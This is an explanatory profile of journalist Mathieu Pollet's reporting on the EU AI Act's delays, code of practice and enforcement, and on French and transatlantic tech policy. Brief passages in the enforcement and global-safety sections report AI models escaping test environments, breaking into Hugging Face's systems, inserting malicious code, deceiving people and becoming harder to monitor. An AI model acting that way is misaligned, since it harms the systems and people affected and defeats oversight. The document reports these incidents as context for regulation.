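# Mathieu Pollet's reporting on the EU AI Act and European technology policy

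## Pollet's career and his reporting on French technology policy

Mathieu Pollet is a technology reporter in Brussels for the European edition of Politico, an American news organisation. He covers telecoms, satellites, media and digital policy, including the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. He previously covered France and technology for Euractiv, a news outlet that specialises in EU affairs.

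AI is a small part of this beat. Of about two dozen posts on Pollet's Bluesky account (2025) from late February to late October, including colleagues' posts that he shared, one concerns the AI Act. In that June post, he and a colleague reported that the European Commission was open to delaying some of the rules. Far more of the posts concern telecoms networks. In March he reported data on how few Europeans have "standalone" 5G, the full version of the technology, which industry needs more than ordinary phone users do. He also interviewed Marc Murtra, the new head of the Spanish operator Telefónica, at Mobile World Congress, the telecoms trade fair in Barcelona. In August he explained why Wi-Fi on European trains works so badly. He also wrote about Russian interference with GPS signals, about the European Media Freedom Act on the day it took effect, and, with Elisa Braun, Max Griera and Ben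 Munster, about a Belgian bribery investigation involving the Chinese company Huawei.

### From Euractiv to Politico

Pollet was at Euractiv by the beginning of 2022, when its podcast introduced him as "our correspondent". His bylines from that year describe him variously as France correspondent, as tech correspondent and as covering both France and technology. The technology desk had four reporters across Brussels, Paris and Berlin, according to *Luca Bertuzzi*, a profile of the desk's former editor by the regulatory news service MLex. Bertuzzi now covers AI full time for MLex, a much narrower job than Pollet's.

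The date of his move to Politico is not on public record, but he was there by February 2025. Journa, an online index of journalists' work, lists two later Politico articles under his name, *3 big fights brewing for Europe's telecom rescue plan* (2025) and *EU capitals say deleting US tech is not realistic* (February 2026). It also lists the French service of the broadcaster Euronews as one of his outlets, without dates.

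Both of his main employers write for people who follow legislation professionally. Euractiv, founded in 1999, concentrates on the stage before the EU legislates, according to EPFL's *Euractiv*, a short reference entry. Politico sells such readers a subscription service, Politico Pro. The service seems close to the newsroom. In one Brussels post, the Politico editor Marion Solletty both coordinated policy coverage and developed the subscription services, according to her biography from the conference Les Rencontres Économiques.

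Politico Pro subscribers pay largely for early access to documents. Pieter Haeck, a senior technology reporter at Politico who often writes with Pollet, used his own feed to point Pro readers to the leaked draft of a Commission strategy on startups. Three stories in Pollet's 2025 feed also lead to Pro: the Murtra interview, an article on a disputed patents bill and the report on delaying the AI Act. A short, technical story about a timetable can matter more to these readers than to the general public, because a company that learns in June that a deadline may slip can lobby for the delay, or hold back spending on compliance, well before the Commission publishes anything.

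Pollet's role in Morning Tech, Politico's technology newsletter, is unclear because he never mentions it in his 2025 posts. Pliauškaitė's *Notes from the IAPP Europe*, written for a privacy professionals' association, describes an event where a Commission spokesperson interviewed leading Brussels tech journalists. Pliauškaitė doesn't name the journalists, so there is no basis for attributing any of the remarks to Pollet.

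### How the EU makes a law, and what the AI Act requires

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws. The proposal then goes to the European Parliament, whose members (MEPs) are elected directly, and the Council, made up of ministers from the national governments. Both amend the proposal and have to agree on a single text. In Parliament, a committee appoints one MEP, the rapporteur, to lead the drafting of Parliament's version. In the Council, the presidency passes to a different country every six months, and that country chairs most of the meetings and negotiates with Parliament on behalf of the others.

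When the negotiators have a deal, both institutions vote on it, and the law enters into force 20 days after it appears in the EU's Official Journal. Companies usually have longer to comply. Bird & Bird's *Technical efforts underway to push AI Act across the finish line*, a law firm's note from 2024, gives the original schedule for the AI Act: six months for the bans, 12 for general-purpose AI, 24 for the Act in general and 36 for some of the high-risk requirements. So for years the law existed but much of it did not yet apply, and governments and companies could still press for changes.

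The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk and bans those at the highest level. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and, with some exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth, on systems that generate child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, takes effect in December 2026.

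High-risk AI systems are the next level below the banned ones. They are either used in a sensitive area, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams or deciding on credit, or serve as a safety part of a regulated product, as in robot-assisted surgery. The provider has to assess and reduce the risks, use data of suitable quality, document the system, ensure it keeps logs and design it so that a person can oversee it. It must also check the system against these requirements before selling it. Providers usually show compliance by following technical standards, which are detailed specifications written by European standards bodies. In May 2026 Parliament and Council agreed to postpone these duties as part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act. The duties now start on 2 December 2027, and on 2 August 2028 for systems inside products such as lifts or toys, according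 to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #102* (2026). Systems at the two lower levels face either no new duties or only transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot.

General-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, have their own rules. Their makers must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of the most capable models, which carry what the Act calls "systemic risk", must also test for serious dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission's AI Office enforces these rules.

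### France's turn in the chair

Pollet's articles that are easiest to read in full date from the first half of 2022, when France held both the presidency of the Council of the EU and its own presidential election. The online journal of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank, carries four of them, all taken or adapted from Euractiv.

The first, *Digital Dirigisme To Dominate France's EU Presidency*, takes its title from the French tradition of state direction of the economy. According to Pollet, France wanted to restrain the American platforms through two laws then under negotiation: the Digital Markets Act (DMA), on competition, and the Digital Services Act (DSA), on platforms' responsibility for what they host. It also wanted €8 billion in EU public money for industrial projects to develop European alternatives, including €1.7 billion for semiconductors and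 €500 million for cloud computing. Its third aim was a deal on taxing multinationals, on which Pollet expected cooperation with Washington to be easier.

Pollet wrote that most French digital leaders backed the plan. However, three of the five industry figures he quotes were critical. They shared the plan's aim but doubted that it would work. Francisco Mingorance of Cispe, a federation of cloud companies, warned that the American giants would end up with the European subsidies. Gaia-X, a project for a common European cloud, had already let them in. Google and the French defence company Thales then announced a "trusted cloud" that would keep data in France. The finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, welcomed it, although he had been calling the same American companies rivals of the state. Thomas Fauré, who runs the French software company Whaller, called the partnership "anything except a sovereign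 strategy".

Pollet gives his own judgement in one line, writing that a purely European cloud "may be unrealistic". One partnership and one minister's approval are weak evidence for a claim about a whole market, but they show that the government and part of the French industry meant different things by tech sovereignty, the aim of making Europe less dependent on foreign technology. For the government, using an American supplier under French conditions could count as sovereignty.

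Pollet thought the DSA talks might outlast the French presidency, which ended in June, but negotiators settled the DMA in March and the DSA in April. ActuIA, a French AI news site, later counted progress on the two laws among the presidency's main digital results. But the Council had already adopted its position on both in November 2021, as Agence Europe's *French Presidency's priorities centre around DSA, DMA and cybersecurity* noted, so France could go straight to negotiating with Parliament.

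On Euractiv's podcast *The Tech Brief*, Pollet also discussed the presidency and how the coming election would affect it.

### The 2022 election and "Buy European"

In April the far-right candidate Marine Le Pen faced President Emmanuel Macron in the run-off. *Le Pen and Fortress France* compares Le Pen's technology programme with everyone else's, and some of it was very different. Le Pen wanted judges alone to decide what platforms take down, and promised a free public social network if Facebook, Instagram and Twitter refused. Under her programme, only French suppliers could bid for military and security contracts. French public data would have to be stored with French or European cloud companies, and European firms would get a "right to process data by default" while foreign ones would have to give extra guarantees.

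Pollet argues that the economic side of this was fairly ordinary. Most candidates supported a "Buy European Act", which would reserve part of public procurement for European companies, as American law does for American ones. The Green candidate, Yannick Jadot, backed it, as did Éric Zemmour, to Le Pen's right, who wanted a fixed share for national companies. Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the left, added the condition that the winning European companies must not be customers of the American giants. His condition addresses the cloud problem, since a French company that runs on Amazon's servers would pass a nationality test without reducing dependence on American providers.

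Macron also shifted after criticism for letting Microsoft host French health data, promising in his manifesto to buy local rather than always buying cheaper. The comparison is persuasive because it rests on the candidates' own proposals. The article is weaker on whether those proposals were possible. It quotes Le Pen's assurance that a preference for French and European suppliers fitted existing law without testing it, although EU rules generally forbid governments to favour domestic bidders over those from other member states, with room for exceptions in defence. Le Pen lost in 2022 and is running again for 2027, as ECFR's *If Marine Le Pen wins* (2026) reports.

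### Platform work

Le Pen also wanted Uber drivers and other gig workers to become employees. Macron did not, which put the French government on Uber's side. *Gig Workers or Full Timers*, from mid-2022, follows the fight in Brussels over a Commission proposal with five criteria for employment. If a platform met two of them, the law would treat its workers as employees unless the platform could prove otherwise. The rapporteur, the Italian Social Democrat Elisabetta Gualmini, wanted to reduce the criteria to guidance for the authorities, so that almost everyone would count as an employee. Centre and conservative MEPs responded with many amendments to keep self-employment open, and some asked for a voluntary code of conduct instead.

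Pollet presents the French approach as one possible compromise. Workers stayed self-employed, and a new public authority organised elections so that they could choose representatives to negotiate with the platforms over pay and conditions. The association that represents Uber and Deliveroo welcomed this, which raises the question of how much the platforms had to concede. The article's figures also favour self-employment. Riders' associations that objected to Spain's 2021 law, which forced platforms to reclassify couriers, said that it had eliminated 8,000 jobs, and two-thirds of the 16,000 couriers in their survey named flexibility as their reason for doing the work. Pollet attributes the figures properly but gives no comparable ones from the unions, which were worried about social protection.

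He expected the centrists to side with the conservatives, and the law did end up weaker than Gualmini wanted. Bourgery-Gonse, another Euractiv reporter, described the February 2024 deal as watered down and without common standards for the continent. France had continued to resist up to that point, and its government called insufficient regard for national systems a "red line" in a position paper.

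### Facial recognition after the Paris final

Of the four articles, only *Champions League Spurs Facial Recognition Debate* is about AI regulation. It describes how French politicians responded to the May 2022 Champions League final between Real Madrid and Liverpool at the Stade de France outside Paris. The match started 35 minutes late, police used tear gas, and thousands of Liverpool supporters with valid tickets queued for hours. Christian Estrosi, the conservative mayor of Nice, attacked the CNIL, France's data protection authority, for obstructing facial recognition. He argued that police cannot safely arrest a thousand fans at a stadium, but with the technology they could identify them and pick them up at home early the next morning.

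Pollet contrasts this with a test at an earlier final, in Cardiff in 2017, where the police system produced 2,470 alerts, of which 173 were correct. He calls this a false-positive rate of 92%. In fact, about 93% of the alerts were wrong, which doesn't mean that the system misidentified 93% of the people who walked past the cameras. Even so, officers who acted on every alert would have stopped about thirteen wrong people for each right one. Privacy International's *Moving Goalposts* also reports more than 2,000 false matches at Cardiff.

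The article then turns to Brussels, where the AI Act was still a draft. The Commission had proposed to ban live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions. Parliament had voted in October 2021 for a ban without exceptions. Pollet correctly predicted that this would be one of the main questions in the final negotiations. The final Act kept the ban and the exceptions.

Estrosi's plan would largely have fallen outside the ban, which covers identification in real time, not picking faces out of recordings to make arrests the next day. The Act classes that use as high-risk and allows police to do it under conditions. The ban also applies only to law enforcement, so it does not cover a football club that screens fans at the gate for its own purposes. Data protection law does, and the CNIL had already used it in 2021 to warn FC Metz over a trial of this kind. The article mentions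 the Metz warning and the draft ban a few paragraphs apart, and a reader could easily think both come from the same rule.

### French AI policy since 2022

The accessible record has nothing by Pollet on the French AI company Mistral, the Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025 or France's position in the talks over the AI Act. Other sources provide some background. In February 2022 the French digital minister, Cédric O, told MEPs that France's EU Council presidency wanted to avoid crowding out AI systems from European companies, according to Agence Europe's *AI, French Presidency of EU Council wants to avoid risk of crowding*. Many now see Mistral as Europe's best hope against its American rivals, according to RTÉ's *Mistral defends military AI, expands data centres* (2026). According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, the summit shifted a series of meetings about AI safety towards the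 adoption of AI. In January 2026, during negotiations on the Digital Omnibus on AI, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *France seeks to split AI Act delay from changes in bid for deeper reform* that Paris wanted to pass the urgent delay separately and use the extra time for larger changes to the Act, an idea that was meeting scepticism.

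## Reporting on the AI Act's deadlines and the code of practice

On 6 June 2025, Pollet and Pieter Haeck reported that the European Commission had "opened the door" to delaying some of the AI Act's rules if guidance or standards for companies weren't ready in time. Only Haeck's one-sentence summary, which Pollet shared, is public.

The story appears to rest on a public remark, not a leak. That day Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, met the EU's digital ministers in Luxembourg and said that if the standards and guidelines were late, "we should not rule out postponing some parts of the AI Act", according to CADE's *EU tech chief Virkkunen opens door to AI act implementation delays*. Bertuzzi (2025) reported the same news on the same day in *EU’s Virkkunen doesn't 'rule out' postponing parts of the AI Act*. Rumours of a delay were already going round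 Brussels, but the person in charge of the law had now acknowledged the possibility in front of ministers.

The carefully worded summary mentions "some" rules without naming them and makes the delay conditional. It doesn't say how long the delay would last or claim that the Commission had decided anything. A politician who declines to rule out a delay may only be trying to placate the ministers present. Six days later Inside Global Tech, a blog by lawyers at the firm Covington, noted that nobody had announced a formal delay or explained how one would work.

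A delay would require a new law, because the Act itself sets the dates, but the EU had passed such laws before. In 2024 it postponed its deforestation law by a year, and in 2025 it took less than seven weeks, from proposal to publication, to delay parts of its corporate sustainability rules.

### Why late standards are a problem

The Act describes what a high-risk AI system has to achieve, mostly in general terms. For example, the data must be sufficiently representative and the accuracy "appropriate". A company that sells software for sorting job applications would look to technical standards for the details it needs, such as which groups to test for, what error rate is acceptable, and what to write down.

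Standards also have legal weight, because if a company follows one that the EU has formally recognised, the authorities presume that it meets the matching requirement of the Act. Without a standard, the company has to develop and defend its own interpretation, and it may have to redo the work when the standard appears. Makers of some biometric systems can normally check their own products if they follow the standards, but until the standards exist they have to bring in an outside assessor.

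CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, had until August 2025 to adopt the standards, a year before the first high-risk duties were due to apply. In a June 2025 newsletter, Smith wrote that they expected to adopt them only in 2026. That would have left companies a few months at best to redesign and document their products. Some countries had also not yet chosen a lead regulator, according to IAPP's *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear*.

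### From "no pause" to a new law

On 3 July nearly 50 chief executives of large European companies asked the Commission for a two-year "clock-stop", according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. The next day the Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier rejected the request. Zawya's *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* quotes him as saying, "There is no grace period. There is no pause."

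Regnier's statement was less final than it sounded, because it described the law as it stood and not what the Commission might propose later. At a briefing that day, which the European Commission recorded, a journalist brought up an interview in which Virkkunen had reportedly promised that a decision on pausing the Act would follow once it was clear how far the standards had progressed. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Decision to pause EU AI Act may come at next AI Board*, gave 18 September as a possible date for the decision and listed Czechia, Denmark and Germany among the governments calling for a pause.

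Still, there was little sign of a change over the summer. By late September, Virkkunen had publicly opposed a delay but insisted that the standards had to be ready, according to MLex's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*. By then, anyone who had read the June report as a forecast would probably have thought it wrong.

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI. Under the proposal, the high-risk duties due in August 2026 could start as late as December 2027, depending on when the standards and the arrangements for checking products were ready, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Pollet and Haeck had reported a similar condition in June.

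The legislators kept the delay but dropped the condition, which would have made the deadline depend on someone else's progress and therefore hard to plan for. In comments that the Council of the EU (2026) collected from national governments, Ireland called fixed extensions "essential to provide legal certainty". Parliament also wanted fixed dates. It adopted its position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*. The vote doesn't measure support for the delay alone, because the same package banned apps that make sexual images of people without their consent.

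The talks between Parliament and Council then failed in late April 2026 over a different question. The centre-right in Parliament, with German backing, wanted machinery and medical devices to follow their own sectors' safety laws instead of the AI Act. The centre-left and several governments refused. Haeck, not Pollet, covered the breakdown for Politico, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*. Without a deal, the original deadline of 2 August would have applied, including to companies that had stopped preparing for it.

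Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, less than six months after the proposal, Fazlioglu notes in *Rewriting the rules of AI*. Parliament approved it in June and the Council followed on 29 June, according to Lexgo's *AI rules are changing again*. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the old deadline.

The June 2025 report holds up well, since the standards were late and the EU did postpone some of the rules. However, the duties for general-purpose AI models began on 2 August 2025 as planned, even though the guidance for them was also late. A company that makes such models would have been wrong to take the June news as a reprieve.

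### Two products under the new timetable

Tools for screening job applicants, for example, count as high-risk AI systems. Companies that sell them originally had until 2 August 2026 to comply and now have until 2 December 2027, 16 months later.

AI in a lift is high-risk only if it is a safety component. Software that chooses which lift to send to each floor probably isn't one, but a system that detects someone between the closing doors probably is. The deadline for the door system moves from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The lift must meet existing lift safety law in the meantime.

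Much of the Act did not move, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* makes clear.

| Rule | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for makers of general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| AI Office can enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Chatbots must tell users that they are AI | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
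| Machine-readable marks on AI content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties: tool that screens job applicants | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties: AI safety part of a lift | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

### The arguments over delay

The companies objected partly to the missing standards and partly to the law itself. In their letter, the chief executives complained of "unclear, overlapping" regulations that could threaten Europe's competitiveness in AI. Airbus, Mercedes-Benz, Philips and Mistral were among the signatories, according to Courthouse News Service's *EU unveils AI code of practice to help businesses comply*. They wanted the pause to cover general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems. The missing standards are a much weaker argument for pausing the rules on general-purpose models, since the makers of those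 models were about to get a code of practice written for them.

In Cooley's *‘Pure Regulatory Chaos’* (2025), Patrick Van Eecke, a partner at the law firm, said that companies froze their compliance work after the Commission published its proposal because a change in the rules could make that work worthless. This seems right, but it supports deciding quickly more than delaying, since the uncertainty came from not knowing whether the proposal would pass before August.

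Some critics of the Act thought a delay was far too little. Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) argues that the Act overregulates high-risk systems, that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that Brussels has only given itself more time.

On the other side, 43 associations wrote to the Commission on 9 July 2025 asking it not to delay or reopen the Act, according to Agence Europe's *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission not to simplify*. EDRi campaigns for digital rights and BEUC represents consumer groups.

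The most specific objection came later and concerns products already on sale, because the high-risk rules are not retroactive. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the AI Act, gave the example of hiring software in an interview for *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026). A tool that reaches the market before 2 December 2027 may stay outside the Act indefinitely, unless its maker substantially alters it after that date. So of two identical tools, one launched in November 2027 and the other in January 2028, only the second would have to comply from the start. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030.

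Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green MEP, called this a loophole and warned that it gives companies a reason to launch their riskiest products early, because those are subject to the most requirements. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, also expected some companies to rush.

The original timetable would already have exempted tools sold before August 2026. The delay adds another 16 months' worth of products, at a time when companies are putting AI into hiring very quickly. The effect depends on what counts as a substantial change. Makers update this kind of software often, so a broad reading would bring most products under the Act within a few years. If the reading is narrow, Caroli's "indefinitely" could be close to literal. Employers have to obey data protection and discrimination law either way.

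The two sides are partly talking about different things. The EU could have both moved the date and changed the rule on older products, since the lack of standards is a good reason for the first and the exemption for the second.

### The code of practice

Pollet doesn't appear to have written about the code of practice. His posts from July 2025, the month the code came out, are about Amazon's lobbyists and Russian propaganda.

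The code is voluntary. Thirteen independent experts drafted it with input from more than 1,000 contributors, including companies, academics and campaigners, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all makers of general-purpose AI models. The third chapter, on safety and security, is only for the few companies with the most advanced models.

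The code of practice was due on 2 May 2025 but came out on 10 July, after interested parties objected to the drafts. That left 23 days before the duties began. A company that signs can show that it complies with the Act by following the code, which means less paperwork and more legal certainty. One that doesn't sign has the same duties and must prove compliance another way.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code of practice. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that xAI, the company behind X, accepted only the safety and security chapter and that Meta refused to sign.

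### Enforcement since August 2026

For their first year, the rules for general-purpose AI models were binding, but the AI Office had no power to punish anyone for breaking them. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes, take a model off the EU market and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

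The staff for this work is small. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 people, including 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. Other counts differ slightly. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the unit that evaluates models at 36 people. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports that Virkkunen had earlier told an MEP that the safety unit had more than 40, most with technical backgrounds.

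The office may get 38 more staff. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, describes them as part of an expansion already under way. Soares reports more precisely that the Commission has proposed the 38 posts and that they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Pour Demain, a think tank that campaigns for strong enforcement, has called for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare. Even with the new posts, the office would probably be well short of that number.

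Despite its small team, the office sent its first formal requests for information to model makers on 24 August, with additional questions for those whose models carry systemic risk, Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents some of these companies and had found the office very cooperative before August.

The first hard case had come in July, days before the powers took effect, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. The case is awkward for the office because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, according to a New York Times article summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Axel Voss, a German centre-right MEP, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

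Around this time, Pollet and Haeck, writing together again, reported a speech in which Virkkunen said that the EU would keep enforcing its rules despite American resistance to international regulation. This is Pollet's only known report that touches on enforcement. Virkkunen's statement of intent doesn't establish whether the office has the staff to carry it out.

In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their recent safety incidents: how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The same month, Pour Demain and other groups sent a letter urging EU leaders to go further, with fines and removal from the market where necessary. They also argued that the strictest duties depend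 on what companies declare about themselves, and that the EU needs the capacity to check those claims.

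## Reporting on American pressure, lobbying and dependence on US technology

Until the autumn of 2026, Pollet's known stories about American pressure on the EU concerned social media and trade, not AI. On 3 March 2025, he reported from Mobile World Congress that Brendan Carr, chair of the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms and broadcasting regulator, had attacked the DSA, the EU's law on online platforms. Carr said the law threatened a kind of censorship "incompatible" with American free speech. In his post about the story, Pollet presented this as part of a wider American warning against EU technology laws, with the DSA as the "prime target".

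Carr has no power over EU law, so he could only criticize it publicly. His criticism is disputable, because the DSA largely leaves it to other laws to define illegal content. It requires platforms to deal with reports of such content, explain what they remove and let users appeal. The largest platforms must also reduce wider risks, such as harm to elections. Critics reply that a platform facing a fine of up to 6% of its turnover will remove lawful posts to be safe. In December 2025 the State Department went further than criticism and barred Thierry Breton, the former EU commissioner who had championed the DSA, from entering the United States.

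AI rules were already under pressure elsewhere, though Carr wasn't targeting them. In February 2025 the US refused to sign the statement of the Paris AI summit, where Vice-President JD Vance warned that over-regulation could hold the industry back, according to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*. In March, Meyer (2025) reported in *Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn* that politicians who had shaped the AI Act feared the EU would weaken it under pressure from the Trump administration and American companies.

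On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the DSA, according to The Next Web's *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*. An attack on the DSA is therefore now partly an attack on the rules for a chatbot. But Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface points out, in an analysis that Uuk summarises, that the DSA covers the service people use, not how a company builds or trains the model behind it.

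### Digital services in the trade war

In April 2025, days after President Donald Trump announced new tariffs on European goods, Pollet, Pieter Haeck and Eliza Gkritsi reported on how the EU might retaliate against American technology companies. Digital services looked like a weak point for Washington because Europe buys so many of them from the US, but Pollet wrote that the EU couldn't decide "how and when" to use that leverage.

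The EU would find it hard to use digital services as leverage against Washington. A cloud subscription doesn't pass through customs as an imported car does, so the EU would have to tax the American companies' revenue, exclude them from public contracts or restrict their services. European customers without a good alternative would bear part of the cost. In July 2025 the EU accepted a 15% American tariff on most of its exports without having retaliated against digital services. In Pollet and his colleagues' reporting, AI rules were not the target of this dispute.

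### A global agreement on AI safety

By September 2026, the US was openly campaigning against the European approach to AI. It urged other countries to avoid that approach at a G20 meeting on innovation in North Carolina, according to Axios' *EU tech chief* (2026). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said at the meeting that policymakers shouldn't treat each emerging technology as "a first-of-its-kind policy problem".

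Virkkunen, the Commission's tech chief, was conciliatory, arguing that America already had hundreds of state rules and that its courts often ended up policing the same problems, as AFP reported in Digital Journal's *Europe, US closer than they look on tech rules* (2026). Her argument is supported by Meta's settlement in August with 51 attorneys general over protections for teenagers, which The Next Web reported. But a settlement binds one company after the harm has happened, whereas the AI Act requires makers of the most capable models to look for dangers in advance.

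Later that month Virkkunen spoke at RAID, a Brussels conference on regulating AI, the internet and data. Pollet and Haeck reported that she would keep seeking an international agreement on AI security despite American resistance. According to Uuk's summary of their article, Virkkunen acknowledged that Washington opposes international regulation because it fears it will harm innovation, but she said well-designed regulation builds the trust that innovation depends on. She also called the AI Act a strong basis for dealing with AI bots.

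As evidence, she cited incidents from that summer in which AI agents had escaped their test environments, inserted malicious code and deceived people. She said talks were under way in the G7 and other forums, and called for national AI safety organisations to cooperate more closely. Trump, by contrast, had dismissed the existential risks of AI as a "hoax".

Virkkunen's argument about trust is plausible for customers such as banks and hospitals, which won't buy a system they can't rely on. It is less convincing as an answer to Washington, which worries that companies under strict rules will fall behind companies without them. A global agreement could solve that problem by binding everyone, but only if the US and China both joined.

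The article also reported that the EU had backed an initiative by Finland and Norway for an international body to monitor AI safety. The initiative's text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), is more cautious, asking UN members only to "explore" creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models pass certain capability thresholds. The leaders also want companies to test models before release and let independent evaluators examine them, and governments to share reports of serious incidents.

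The signatories listed on 21 September were the European Commission and 20 countries, including Finland and Norway. Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries the next day in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The original list included only eight of the EU's 27 member states. France, Italy and Poland were missing, as were the US and China. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen signed, but her signature doesn't commit the national governments.

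### What has happened since

In the same week as Virkkunen's speech, technology companies signed a "morally binding" accord to police themselves after a meeting at the White House, according to Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026). The American government thus accepted some safety measures, and disagreed with Brussels mainly over who should set the rules and whether anyone could enforce them.

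On 9 November nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration in Paris, promising a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models, a shared public repository for non-sensitive results, and better warning of serious incidents. Developers also committed to having ways to shut down models under their control, including during training. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, but not the US government or the Commission.

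The declaration is more detailed than the September call and has the companies' signatures, which matters because they control the models. But it creates no international institution. The signatories agreed to explore whether "a cooperation mechanism would help" and left oversight to national authorities.

Later in November the Financial Times reported that the EU was renewing its push for a global pact, hoping that the midterm elections had weakened Trump. Democrats had won both chambers of Congress, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. According to Uuk's summary, von der Leyen saw an opportunity to work with Congress but expected it to take time, while Virkkunen was pursuing the issue through the G7, the G20 and the UN.

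The new Congress could pass American AI laws closer to Europe's, if it had the votes to overcome a veto. But only the president can negotiate an international agreement, and a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. The election therefore helps Brussels less than the change of majority might suggest.

The international forums haven't delivered much either. The G7's 2025 statement on AI doesn't contain the word "safety", as Kraus (2025) points out in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*. Safety was back on the agenda at the June 2026 summit, but the outcome highlighted in the Council of the EU's *Timeline* is about children's use of chatbots. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* also lists sharing information about incidents among the subjects discussed, which is closer to what Virkkunen wants.

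On 1 December Politico reported that several EU ministers had called for a global agreement on AI safety after new warnings from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A summary of the report by the Belarusian news site Хартия'97, *В ЕС предложили заключить глобальное соглашение о безопасности ИИ* (2026), doesn't name the report's author. Hungary's technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, wanted the EU to take a common position and start the negotiations itself. His French counterpart, Anne Le Hénanff, wanted Europe to do more to shape international rules. Poland's Dariusz Standerski said that legislation wasn't enough and that Europe also needed investment and automatic defences against cyberattacks. Support among European governments seems to be growing, but these were statements by individual ministers, and there is still no sign that Washington will join.

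### Could Washington cut Europe off?

On 23 June 2025, Pollet published an article with the headline claim that Trump could "pull the plug on the internet" and that Europe "can't do anything about it". He argues that Europe's reliance on American cloud companies gives Washington the power to disrupt the continent. These companies rent out computing power and storage over the internet, so customers don't have to run their own machines.

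The American Bazaar, a US news site, describes how this could happen. The American government would order Amazon, Microsoft and Google to stop serving Europe. Banks, hospitals, logistics companies and public authorities that store data and run software on those companies' servers would then suffer outages. They couldn't quickly move to a European provider such as France's OVHcloud, because the European companies would need months or years to add enough capacity.

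The risk that an American provider will turn off its service is different from surveillance, the older European worry about the American cloud. American law can require a company to hand over data even when the server is in Europe. Encryption can protect a customer against that if the customer alone holds the key, but it doesn't help when the provider turns the service off.

Taken literally, the headline is wrong about the internet, which is made up of many connected networks. European operators run most of the ones Europeans use to get online. Traffic between Paris and Berlin doesn't need to cross the Atlantic, and European organisations manage national domains such as .fr and .de. If the American clouds closed, phones would still connect and websites on European servers would still load. But the closure could still disrupt the lives of people whose bank, employer and doctor all depended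 on those clouds.

The headline's "can't do anything about it" is also too strong. Europe couldn't replace American cloud services overnight, but a hospital can keep a copy of its records elsewhere and practise working from it, and governments can move their most important systems first. Editors usually write headlines, so it would be unfair to attribute every word of this one to Pollet.

The American Bazaar quotes Zach Meyers of the Brussels think tank CERRE as saying that a cut-off of US technology "isn't quite as implausible" as it had seemed six months earlier, because Trump was so hostile to the EU. OVHcloud's chief executive, Benjamin Revcolevschi, went further and called the risk of a shutdown "the new paradigm". His company sells an alternative to US cloud services, so his warning is weaker evidence than Meyers's.

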